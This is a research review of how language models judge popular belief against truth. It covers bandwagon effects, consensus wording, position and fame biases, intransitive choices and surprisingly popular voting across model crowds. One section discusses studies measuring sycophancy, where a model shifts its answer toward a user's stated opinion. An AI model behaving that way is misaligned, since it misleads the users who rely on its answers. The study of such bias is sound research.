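
| The group's word | Average rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 |
| A word it never wrote, partly similar in meaning | 24 |
| A word it never wrote, far in meaning | 0 |

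For the first kind of word, one participant was enough for a 22-point rise, and going from five participants to ten made almost no difference. The effect of ten participants ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash, so newer models are also affected. With only ten sentences, the exact figures could easily change, but the difference between 49 and 0 is too large to dismiss.

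If this pattern extends to beliefs, a model that firmly rejects a claim should be unlikely to call it true just because it is told that most people believe it. The same remark could affect the answer much more when the question is about what most people believe. Even a model that answers the medical question correctly could accept "Most Americans believe that people with amnesia forget their own names," because it is a plausible claim about Americans.

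### Consensus wording and human readers

People don't reliably fall for consensus wording either. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, created FrameRef, a large collection of factual claims rewritten in five styles. The consensus style adds phrases such as "It is widely acknowledged that". To test whether the styles affected people, they collected 2,400 judgements from 120 participants on the accuracy of original and rewritten claims.

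On unfamiliar topics, participants accepted 44% of false claims in the consensus style and 52% in the plain style. This is the opposite of a bandwagon effect, but the difference may well be due to chance. On familiar topics, they accepted false claims more often than not in several styles, including the plain one, though the evidence for this was weaker for the consensus style than for the plain one. Overall, style made a statistically significant difference for false claims but not for true ones. These results don't show that saying "everyone knows" makes people more likely to believe a claim.

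De Lima and colleagues also had a second model check whether each rewritten claim still raised the same yes-or-no question as the original, and this by-product of the study is more relevant to language models. Claims rewritten in the consensus style failed the check 19% of the time, more than any other style, while those that appealed to an unnamed authority failed only 3% of the time. The checking model was small and surely made mistakes, but the difference makes sense because "It is widely acknowledged that X" can be read as a claim about X or about what people acknowledge. If X is a popular myth, it may be true that people widely acknowledge it even though X is false.

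Researchers who add "most people believe" to a truth question need to make clear which claim the model should judge. If the prompt is "Most people believe X. True or false?", a model that answers "true" may mean that most people believe X, not that X is true. Asking "Most people believe X. Is X true?" avoids this ambiguity.

### When following an asserted consensus makes sense

A remark that most people believe something is evidence about what people believe. It may also be weak evidence that the belief is true, because people tend to believe more true things than false ones. A short calculation shows how differently the remark should affect estimates of the belief's popularity and its truth.

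Suppose a user says, "Most people here believe X," and the model knows nothing else about X. Let *T* mean that X is true and *M* mean that most people there believe it. Assume that:

- X is as likely to be true as false
- most people believe 70% of true claims of this kind and 50% of false ones
- users are four times as likely to make the remark when *M* holds as when it doesn't, whether or not X is true

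Before the remark, the probability of *M* is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, or odds of 1.5 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the remark multiplies those odds by four, to 6 to 1, or a probability of 86%.

The remark bears on truth only through what people believe, so its effect on the odds of *T* is much smaller:

(4 × 0.7 + 0.3) / (4 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 3.1 / 2.5 = 1.24

The probability that X is true therefore rises only from 50% to 55%. The table adds a second case, in which the model already has good evidence that X is a myth. It also adds a last column for a poll that settles what people believe.

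| | Before | After the remark | After a perfect poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown claim: most people believe it | 60% | 86% | 100% |
| Unknown claim: it is true | 50% | 55% | 58% |
| Known myth: most people believe it | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Known myth: it is true | 2% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

The numbers are invented, but the general result doesn't depend on them much. If true claims are only somewhat more popular than false ones, even knowing for certain that a claim is popular gives you only weak evidence that it is true. A model that moved both answers by the same amount would be wrong about at least one of them.

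The best argument for trusting majorities more than this goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If 1,000 people judge a claim independently and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right more than 99% of the time. This is a good reason to trust a crowd's average guess at the weight of an ox. The argument fails for the amnesia myth because beliefs about amnesia aren't independent. Most come from the same films, so a thousand opinions may contain little more evidence than a handful. Tests of popular misconceptions also select claims that many people get wrong, so popularity is a worse guide in those tests than in everyday life.

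The calculation also shows why not every change of answer is sycophancy. A model that is unsure about a reasoning problem should consider changing its answer when six others disagree, unless it has reason to think they all made the same mistake. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating sycophancy from a response to evidence by measuring a model's probability estimate with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from an unnamed third party, and with the same opinion from the user. It treats the shift caused by the third party's opinion as a response to evidence, and only the extra shift when the opinion comes from the user as sycophancy.

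They found such extra shifts across several models and three tasks. In one task, models judged whether people in a given country would consider an action acceptable. This is closer to a majority question than anything else in this area, although it concerns social norms, not facts.

Comparing the effect of a user's opinion with that of a third party's works better for questions about what most people believe than for questions about what is true, where the user may know more about the subject than an unnamed third party. "I believe X" and "my neighbour believes X" each report one person's opinion, so they should change an estimate of public opinion by about the same small amount. If the user's opinion changes it more, the user's possible expertise rarely justifies the difference.

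A different test is needed when the user claims that most people believe something, because believing the user is often reasonable. One option is to make a false claim about a well-documented majority, such as telling a model that most Greeks know antibiotics don't kill viruses, when only 23% did in the Eurobarometer survey. If the model gives the survey's answer without the claim and the user's answer with it, it has replaced good evidence with weak testimony. If it gives the wrong answer both times, the problem is that it lacks the correct information.

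### Paraphrases and negations

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the new wording contains no opinion. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 questions about their own views on topics such as education and technology, each with five paraphrases. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither", with randomness set to the minimum. For DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about nine in ten answers matched the most common answer to that question. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were somewhat less consistent.

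A high score of this kind can be misleading, because a model that always says yes is perfectly consistent. The researchers therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model says yes to 90% of questions whatever their content, two of its answers will match by chance 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 88% then gives a kappa of only 0.33. The measured kappas were 0.64 to 0.67 for the three more consistent models but only 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3. Those two models gave the same answer 93% of the time, which could be because both usually gave the same default answer.

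Some of the inconsistency is legitimate, because the paraphrases don't all mean the same thing. The first question in one set is whether higher education should be free for students. Its paraphrases include whether governments should eliminate tuition fees and whether free university "would be fair". Someone could think free university is fair and still oppose it as too expensive.

Negating a statement is a stricter test because it should reverse the answer. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) used 12 statements, such as "The earth is flat", and a negated version of each. The researchers assigned opinions to pairs of model-run agents, which then discussed a statement for five rounds. After each round, both agents rated their agreement with the statement and with its negation from −2 to +2. The questions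 asked for the agents' own views, though the agents were defending the opinions they had been assigned.

The two ratings make it possible to separate a view from a habit of agreeing. If *a* is the rating of the statement and *b* the rating of its negation, a simple measure of the habit is

agreement bias = (*a* + *b*) / 2

Ratings of +1.5 and −1.5 give a bias of 0, while ratings of +1.5 and +0.5 give a bias of 1, so the model leans towards agreeing with whatever it reads. Brockers and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model, which also estimated how far the agents influenced each other. They found that agreement bias varied by model. It was strong in Llama 3.1 8B, moderate in two versions of Mixtral, almost absent in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1, and reversed in Qwen2.5 7B. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Braun that also found a bias towards "no"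 when questions asked for agreement.

Neither study asked about majorities, but a yes-or-no majority question can produce the same bias. A model that leans towards "yes" will overestimate how many statements most people accept, and it will look accurate on a test of mostly popular statements. The remedy is to ask about the claim and its denial in separate chats. For the amnesia myth, the model should answer "yes" when asked whether most Americans believe patients typically *cannot* recall their own names, and "no" when asked whether most believe patients typically *can*.

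The placement of the negation matters because "Most people don't believe X" can mean that fewer than half believe it or that more than half think it false. These meanings differ when so many people are undecided that neither side has a majority. Asking what percentage believe X and what percentage think it false avoids the ambiguity, and the two estimates should add up to no more than 100%.

Even that check can fail, because people's answers also depend on the wording, as they did for the statement that memory works like a video camera. A model that gives seemingly contradictory estimates for a statement and its reverse may be predicting people's answers to both correctly. A researcher needs survey results for both wordings to tell accurate prediction from an agreement bias.

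## What changes when the model must choose between two options

Asking a model to choose between two options avoids some problems with yes-or-no questions. A model's habit of saying "yes" has no effect when the options are a claim and its denial, and researchers don't have to guess whether "No, that's a myth" was meant as an estimate of public opinion. But the choice may depend on which option comes first or contains the more familiar name, and the format may push a model to take a side when opinion is evenly split.

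### A direct test

The most useful experiment would ask models both "Which is more widely believed?" and "Which is true?" about the same pair of claims. No published study seems to have done this. The closest comparison used 4,407 commonsense statements, presented one at a time, and asked for the majority's view and the model's own view, but not whether each statement was true.

Testing the amnesia claim against its denial would take only four prompts. An experimenter would ask each of the two questions in a separate chat, once with the claim first and once with the denial first. The test also needs a survey showing how popular both options are in a named population. In this case, the figures are 83% of American adults for the claim and 14% for the denial. The table shows how often, in per cent, five imagined models would pick the myth.

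| Model | More widely believed? Myth first | More widely believed? Myth second | True? Myth first | True? Myth second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the question | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the true option | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the popular option | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always picks the first option | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Follows the question but leans towards the first option | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |

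The fourth model shows why both orders are necessary. If the myth came first in the majority question and second in the truth question, this model would get a perfect framing shift of 1 without reading either option. With both orders, let *p*₁ be the probability of picking the myth when it comes first and *p*₂ the probability when it comes second. Then

average preference = (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / 2

position effect = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / 2

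The fifth model's average preference for the myth is 85% under the majority question and 15% under the truth question, with a position effect of 15 points for both questions. Averaging stops position bias from favouring either option, but it can't recover an answer that the bias has hidden. The model that always picks the first option averages 50%, whatever it has learned about amnesia.

"More widely believed" doesn't mean quite the same as "believed by most people", because more people can believe a claim than its denial without a majority believing it. An experimenter could also pair two separate claims if the same survey measured both and only one is true. This would provide many more items, but a pair might contain two majority beliefs, or none.

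Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. One is to ask "Which is *less* widely believed?" in half the prompts, because a model that just picks the more familiar sentence would pick it under both wordings. The other is to ask in a separate chat what percentage of people believe each option, and check whether the choice agrees with the percentages. Using 100 different pairs would also be better than repeating one pair 100 times, since a model's estimates may be much more accurate for one population or topic than another.

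### Does order matter much?

Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, had six models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose the better of two texts in both orders. The texts ranged from advertising slogans to academic abstracts. Because there was no answer key, Li estimated how often the models were wrong from how often they contradicted themselves. If each answer is wrong with probability ε, independently of the other answer, the possible outcomes for a pair are:

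- right in both orders: (1 − ε)²
- wrong in both orders: ε²
- a different choice in each order: 2ε(1 − ε)

If ε is 0.2, these are 64%, 4% and 32%. When a model makes the same choice in both orders, that choice would then be right 94% of the time.

Li also estimated separate error rates for pairs with the better text first and pairs with it second. The two rates were similar, which suggests that the models were generally unreliable rather than strongly biased toward one position. But these were judgements of quality, and the assumption of independent errors would often fail for popular myths. A model that wrongly predicts that most Americans understand amnesia will pick the denial in both orders. Agreement between the orders is therefore necessary, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct.

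### Choosing against one's own figures

Deciding which of two claims more people believe requires comparing two numbers, as does deciding which of two rivers is longer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on numerical comparisons, all of them truth questions. The comparisons covered ten attributes, including building height, city population, pepper heat and the number of followers a person has.

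The researchers paired each item with one from the lower half of the range and one from the upper half. Each pair appeared in 12 prompts. Three wordings asked which item had the higher value and three asked which had the lower, and each wording was used with the items in both orders. The researchers also asked the models for each value directly, using three wordings and keeping the estimate the model was most confident in.

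The models often made choices that contradicted their own figures. A model might give the Danube's length as 2,850 km and the Rhine's as 1,230 km, yet choose the Rhine as the longer river. On average, every model would have done better by comparing the figures it gave. The smallest models chose barely better than chance. Larger models chose better, but not always because their figures were more accurate. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave more accurate figures than much bigger models but made worse choices.

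To find out what drove the choices, Lehmann and colleagues had to separate knowledge from shortcuts that usually lead to the same answer. Mount Everest is famous *because* it is the tallest mountain, so a model that always picks the more famous mountain will look knowledgeable. For every comparison, they recorded whether each of four cues favoured the right answer:

- its position in the prompt
- its fame, measured by page views
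- its association with words such as "longest"
- the model's own figures

Four cues that each point one way or the other give 16 combinations, and the researchers drew the same number of comparisons from each. In this balanced subset, every cue favours the right answer exactly half the time, and knowing where one cue points reveals nothing about the others. They then calculated a risk ratio for each cue:

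risk ratio = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer / accuracy when it favours the wrong one

A ratio of 1 means the cue makes no difference. The table gives the approximate ratios and shows what they would mean for a hypothetical model that is right 60% of the time overall.

| Cue | Risk ratio in the study | Ratio used in the example | Accuracy when the cue favours the right answer | Accuracy when it favours the wrong answer |
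|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | up to almost 2 | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| Fame | 1.1 to 1.25 | 1.2 | 65% | 55% |
| Word association | 1.05 to 1.15 | 1.1 | 63% | 57% |
| Model's own figures | up to about 1.5 | 1.5 | 72% | 48% |

Order was the strongest of the three shortcuts in every model, and in most small and medium-sized models it mattered more than the model's own figures. Qwen3 1.7B had the highest ratio for order, while the largest models had the highest ratios for their own figures. Fame had a smaller effect, but it appeared at every model size.

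Larger models were also better at choosing when to rely on their figures. In cases where the figures and the shortcuts favored different options, the 32-billion-parameter models followed their figures when the gap between the two figures was larger, by about 0.79 standard deviations on average, than when they followed the shortcuts. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the difference was only about 0.04. Choosing the more famous option is reasonable when the figures are rough and close together, but the small models did so even when their figures clearly pointed to the answer.

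Letting the Qwen3 models reason in writing raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. Their choices also agreed with their figures more often, by about the same amount, but many still contradicted them. In a sample of the reasoning, some models seemed to pick an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. Others gave numbers that differed from those they had given when asked directly.

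If the same weakness affects majority questions, a model could estimate that 80% of Americans believe the amnesia myth and still choose the statement denying the myth as the more widely believed option. Researchers who use only pairwise comparisons would conclude that the model doesn't know public opinion. If they also collect percentages and the two conflict, the percentages are probably the better guide, although the evidence for that comes from questions about rivers and buildings. Current frontier models are much stronger than the ones in this study and probably contradict themselves less.

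### When the wrong answers are famous

A newer test, PopMCQ, focuses on fame. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) took 12,210 factual questions from four existing collections and gave each four options. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and a fixed rule chose among them based on fame, measured by Wikipedia page views. The paper calls this measure "popularity", but page views show how much attention a person, place or thing gets, not how many people believe an answer.

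Each question appeared in six conditions. The table gives the average accuracy of 22 open-weight models across the four collections, in per cent.

| Condition | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | three chosen at random | 42.5 |
| Popular trap | the three most famous, all more famous than the right answer | 43.8 |
| Gradient | high, medium and low fame, all more famous than the right answer | 42.4 |
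| Direct contest | the most famous one and two of medium fame | 40.1 |
| Reverse | three less famous than the right answer, where possible | 43.3 |
| None of the above | the most famous one and two of the least famous, with "None of the above" as the right answer | 14.5 |

The paper's summary reports that models in the popular trap chose famous wrong answers 66% of the time. That figure matches one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one collection. The average across all models and collections was 53.6%.

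Even the average is weak evidence of a preference for fame. It counts choices from the more famous half of the options, which are always wrong in the trap, so any model that makes many mistakes will score high. The average error rate in the trap was 56.2%, almost the same as that average. DeepSeek-V2-Lite got 68.9% of the questions wrong in the trap and 68.8% wrong at baseline, so making the wrong answers more famous hardly changed how many mistakes it made.

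The other headline figure is a correlation of −0.89 between choosing correctly and the fame of the chosen option, again for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The average for all 22 models was −0.88. Both figures are close to −1, the strongest possible negative correlation, but a negative correlation was almost inevitable because the right answer in the trap is always the least famous option.

A simple calculation shows how much of the negative correlation is built in. If every question had the same four levels of fame, a model whose choices didn't depend on fame would have a correlation of −0.91, assuming it picked the right answer 44% of the time and spread its mistakes evenly over the three wrong answers. Random guessing would give −0.77. The average of −0.88 is therefore no evidence that fame made the models more likely to pick an answer. The positive correlation in the reverse condition has the same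 problem, because there the researchers made the right answer the most famous wherever they could.

Abdallah and colleagues also argue that the errors don't just reflect missing knowledge, because 29% of the mistakes in the trap were on questions the same model got right in the reverse condition. Averaged over the four collections, models were wrong in the trap but right in reverse on 16.4% of all questions. But accuracy was half a percentage point higher in the trap, so models must have been right in the trap and wrong in reverse on about 16.9% of questions. Changing the wrong answers clearly affected the models, but it corrected errors about as often as it caused them.

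The better comparison is accuracy on the same questions in different conditions. The table gives results, in per cent, for MuSiQue, a collection of 874 questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Baseline | Popular trap | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
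| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 6.4 points in the trap and Gemini's by 7.4. With 874 questions, drops of that size are unlikely to be chance, though the gains of about 2 points in the reverse condition could be. These drops in the stronger models are the study's best evidence that famous wrong answers mislead models. Perhaps the weaker models knew too few of the answers for fame to make much difference.

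Fame can also make a wrong answer easier to reject. On the largest collection, with 9,584 questions about named people, places and things, all 22 open-weight models did better in the trap than at baseline. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some globally famous names fit the question badly, while a wrong answer chosen at random may be more plausible. Fame and plausibility were only weakly correlated, but using famous names as wrong answers still changes plausibility as well as fame.

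The reverse condition is a weaker comparison than it looks. Most of the right answers were obscure, so the researchers couldn't always find three wrong answers that were even less famous. In those cases they reused the baseline question, which made the two conditions more alike.

The paper proposes a correction called PopDebias, which lowers each option's probability according to its fame. It raised average accuracy in the trap from 43.8% to 75.8%, but always choosing the least famous option would score 100% there. The 7.2-point gain at baseline is more meaningful, although it also benefits from most of the right answers being obscure. In the reverse condition, the gain was 2.5 points.

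### Fame is not belief

In one PopMCQ question, the right answer was Marie de' Medici, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the more famous Marguerite of Valois. This doesn't mean that most people believe the answer it chose. Most have probably never thought about the question, so neither name is a popular belief the way the amnesia myth is. Page views also can't distinguish a claim from its denial, since both are about the same subject.

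The more famous option can still be the more widely believed one. Suppose a survey found that most people in some country think Sydney is the capital of Australia. If a model were asked whether Sydney or Canberra is the more widely believed answer and chose Sydney, it would be right, but it might have chosen Sydney only because the city is more famous. To test whether the model is judging what people believe or just choosing the more famous option, an experiment would need some pairs in which the less famous option is more widely believed.

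How common a word is doesn't reliably predict whether models choose it. *The One-Word Census* compared the models' favourite answers with how often the words appear in text. In just 14 of 96 categories, the favourite was also the most common in text of all the words the models gave. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but when models had to name a vegetable, they chose "potato" in only 4 of 828 answers and "carrot" in 92%. These were free choices with no right answer, so something other than word frequency must have made "carrot" the default.

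Fame probably matters most when a model has learned little about a subject. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) examined models' answers to open questions about films, songs and basketball. When a model had linked the question only weakly to the right answer, it tended to give a more familiar wrong answer, often with high confidence. The tendency was clearer for basketball, which the models had learned less about. This suggests that fame can lead to wrong answers even when the prompt offers no famous name to choose.

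These studies suggest that a model answering a majority question may pick the option that sounds more familiar if it has seen no survey on the subject. For whole claims, the equivalent of fame might be how often a sentence appears in text. This could make popular myths look even more popular, because both believers and debunkers repeat them, and ordinary true beliefs look less popular, because people rarely write them down. None of the studies tested this, but an experimenter could by choosing pairs in which the more frequently written claim is the less popular one.

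### Pressure to take a side

Some questions about what most people believe have no clear answer because opinion is evenly split, and a choice between two options hides this. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) studied how the format affects whether a model stays neutral. It used questions on which people disagree, such as whether it is better to have a large social circle or a few close friends. It measured the models' own judgements, not their estimates of what most people think.

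Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, first answered the questions and could say that the matter was debatable. They then judged pairs of short texts that argued for opposite sides. They could declare a tie, but did so much less often than they had given neutral answers. On controversial public questions, the share of neutral responses fell by 79 to 96 percentage points, depending on the model. The share also fell for every model in the other six categories, which included moral dilemmas and unsolved scientific questions.

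A judge could prefer the better argument without agreeing with it, because the instructions asked it to consider qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth. Its choice therefore doesn't mean that it revealed an opinion it had hidden before. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges gave weight to reasoning and presentation, and that GPT-4o became extremely neutral when it judged one-word answers such as "yes" and "no". Models also followed a claimed majority in the bandwagon experiments, which used the same judging format, so a judge's verdict can reflect several things besides its view of the question.

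The researchers' preliminary trial with GPT-4o is more relevant to a short majority question. When the model answered directly and the prompt offered no neutral option, it often picked one of the two sides. It was more likely to stay neutral when the prompt offered that option. A pairwise test that offers only "claim" and "denial" may therefore produce a confident answer about a population that is split 50 to 50.

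Adding an option such as "Neither is clearly more widely believed" would help, but models may not use it well. In one PopMCQ condition, "None of the above" was the right answer, but the 22 models chose it only 14.5% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing. On MuSiQue the figure was 3.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 68.6% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These two models' scores were much closer in the other conditions, so the gap probably comes more from how they respond to that option than from differences in knowledge.

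An experiment that offers a neutral option should therefore include some items on which opinion is evenly split, where the neutral option is correct, and others on which a clear majority holds one view, where it is wrong. Otherwise, a model that always or never picks the neutral option could look well informed.

### Choices that don't form a ranking

With three or more claims, a model might also contradict itself by choosing A over B, B over C and then C over A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such contradictions are only random noise around a single ranking.

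The researchers had seven open-weight models compare every pair in four sets of 50 items (1,225 pairs per set). For two sets, the models answered factual questions about which US city has more people and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. For the other two, they gave their own judgements about which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The researchers used four wordings, showed each pair in both orders, and gave the items random labels.

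If a model has one ranking and its choices vary only through independent noise, its probabilities should follow a rule. Suppose that it picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. Then

P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C)

For example, if the model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the rule requires it to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A result of 75% would break the rule, even though the model still usually picks A. The model can therefore break the rule without forming a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

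In nearly every combination of model and task, Chawla and colleagues found more and larger violations than a single noisy ranking could explain. The violations remained significant in all of those combinations when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. Some violations were full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly chose to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

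They explain this by proposing that a model can switch between several rankings, each consistent on its own. Cities are the clearest example because they have a correct ranking. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices fitted a mixture in which Denver ranked 3rd in two of the rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the ranking with the most weight. The rule failed in 13.8% of groups of three cities that included Denver, compared with 5.7% on average.

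This explanation often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, but the researchers acknowledge that noise affecting several comparisons at once could produce a similar pattern. On city populations, however, one ranking was enough for Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, and very nearly enough for Qwen 3.6 35B.

The result affects how to interpret probabilities in a pairwise majority question. If in 60% of runs a model picks a myth as the more widely believed option, it may be mildly confident each time, or it may be switching between two incompatible estimates of public opinion, one with the myth far ahead and one with it far behind. Asking for percentages in repeated runs would help distinguish these cases, because the estimates would cluster around one value in the first case and two in the second.

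Cycles can also reveal errors without a survey. In any one population, each claim has a single level of popularity, so correct answers must form a ranking. If a model picks A as more widely believed than B, B as more widely believed than C, and C as more widely believed than A, at least one answer is wrong. But a consistent ranking can still be wrong. On the difficult half-life task, the choices of three models fitted one ranking, and the researchers suspect that those models had learned too little about the subject for several rankings to influence their choices.

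Pairwise comparisons are a poor way to rank many claims. Under Li's assumption of independent errors, the chance that the top item among *N* wins every comparison in both orders is

(1 − ε)^(2(*N* − 1))

With an error rate of 10%, the chance is 81% for two items but only 15% for ten. Comparing 100 claims in both orders also takes 9,900 prompts, while asking what percentage of people believe each claim takes 100. If the results of Lehmann and colleagues carry over from physical facts to public opinion, the percentages would also give the more accurate ranking.

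## Whether predicting the popular answer and knowing the true one are separate abilities

To answer both questions about the amnesia myth correctly, a model must label the claim false and predict that most Americans believe it. It may use a separate ability for each answer, or a single estimate of what sounds right that happens to work for both. Researchers have looked for a difference by applying a voting method designed for people to groups of models, and by examining the activity inside individual models.

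### The surprisingly popular rule

A majority vote gives the wrong answer when most people share a mistake. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because the city is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, work through the example with invented figures:

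| Group | Share of voters | Vote | Predicted share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe it is Philadelphia | 80% | yes | 95% |
| Know it is Harrisburg | 20% | no | 80% |

The average prediction is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% for "yes", which leaves 8% for "no". The rule picks "no" because 20% vote for it, more than predicted.

People answer a truth question when they vote and a majority question when they predict, so the rule works only if some people answer the two differently. The people who know about Harrisburg must also know that most others don't. If they had the curse of knowledge and predicted that only 10% would vote yes, the average prediction would fall to 78%. The actual yes vote of 80% would then be higher than predicted, and the rule would pick the wrong answer. The rule would also fail if the mistaken voters predicted 75% instead of 95%, because the average prediction would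 be 76%, again below the actual vote.

In theory, the rule works even if nobody is certain of the answer. Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds. In the real one, 60% of people vote yes. In the other, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% vote yes. People know both figures but not which world they live in, so their predictions fall between the two. The average prediction is therefore above 60%, and "no" is surprisingly popular because more people vote for it than predicted. They proved that with a large crowd of ideal reasoners, the rule always picks the answer that the available evidence best supports, and that no method using only votes and confidence can do the same.

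Real people are less reliable. On 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote, with a reduction of 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. People predicted a nearly even split on most of the general knowledge questions, so the rule had little chance to overturn a majority. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to ranking four items and tested it on 720 people. The extended method beat ordinary voting even when the votes and the predictions were each no better than guesses.

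### When models predict other models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried the rule on five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They used truth questions with two possible answers from four main benchmarks:

- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
- 100 commonsense questions from Com2Sense
- 100 questions about events that happened after the models' training data ended
- 35 expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be very hard for AI

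Each model answered every question 25 times at each of two randomness settings. The researchers combined the answers in five ways: a majority vote, the most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On the future events, every method's accuracy was close to 50%. The table shows the percentage accuracy on two of the other benchmarks when only answers from the same model were combined.

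| Model | BoolQ: single answer | BoolQ: majority | BoolQ: surprisingly popular | Expert: single answer | Expert: majority | Expert: surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.1 | 61.0 | 60.1 | 27.3 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.1 | 80.0 | 82.0 | 11.7 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.8 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 28.2 | 25.1 | 22.8 |
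| Qwen3 235B | 69.9 | 69.9 | 72.1 | 21.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 |

With 100 questions, each voting rule's BoolQ figure has a margin of error of 7 to 10 points, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

The Com2Sense results are best set aside. GPT-OSS 20B's single answers were right 62.5% of the time, but its majority votes were right only 38.9%. Such a gap is possible only if the wrong answer usually won narrowly. Narrow majorities should often flip when the randomness setting changes, but the majority answer flipped in only 1.5% of cases. A fault in how the answers were read or counted seems a more likely explanation.

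Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that models are much better at predicting the collective answer than at identifying the correct one. They describe a strong correlation between predicted and actual votes and a weak one between confidence and accuracy, but give no figure for either in the text.

This is weak evidence that models can predict *people's* answers, because the prompt was "What percentage of language models will answer YES to this question?" If most models correctly answer NO to the amnesia claim, the right prediction is close to 0%, even though 83% of Americans agree with it.

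If a model is better at predicting the popular answer than at giving the true one, that is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate. Suppose a model's own answer is true on 70% of questions and matches the answer most other models give on 90%. If it always predicts that other models will answer as it does, its predictions will be right 90% of the time, though it has used only its own answers.

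### Shared mistakes

Models often agree even when they are wrong. Yes-or-no questions are a poor way to study this because they have only one wrong answer, so Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also looked at problems from a mathematics benchmark. On 53% of the problems that more than one model got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer.

They also tested whether models agree when a question has no correct answer. Each of 10,000 prompts gave the models 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The agreement between some pairs of models, measured by Cohen's kappa, was as high as 0.35. Kappa already adjusts for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared preference for one letter can't explain this. The models must have responded to particular strings in similar ways, perhaps by choosing a letter that appeared in them. This shows that models share habits as well as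 knowledge, but it doesn't show how many of their factual mistakes come from those habits.

Shared errors greatly reduce the value of extra votes. If *n* voters are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The largest crowds in the study had 125 votes, 25 from each of the five models. If the correlation between votes were 0.35, an illustrative figure, those 125 votes would be equivalent to about 2.8 independent votes, and a million votes would be equivalent to about 2.9.

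A unanimous vote can therefore be wrong. *JuryProbe* (2026) gives examples of false claims that three model judges all accepted, such as that Steve Jobs was born on October 28, 1955. That is Bill Gates's birthday, and all three judges rejected the claim when they saw a reference text. Such errors are common among models, but nothing suggests that most people believe these claims.

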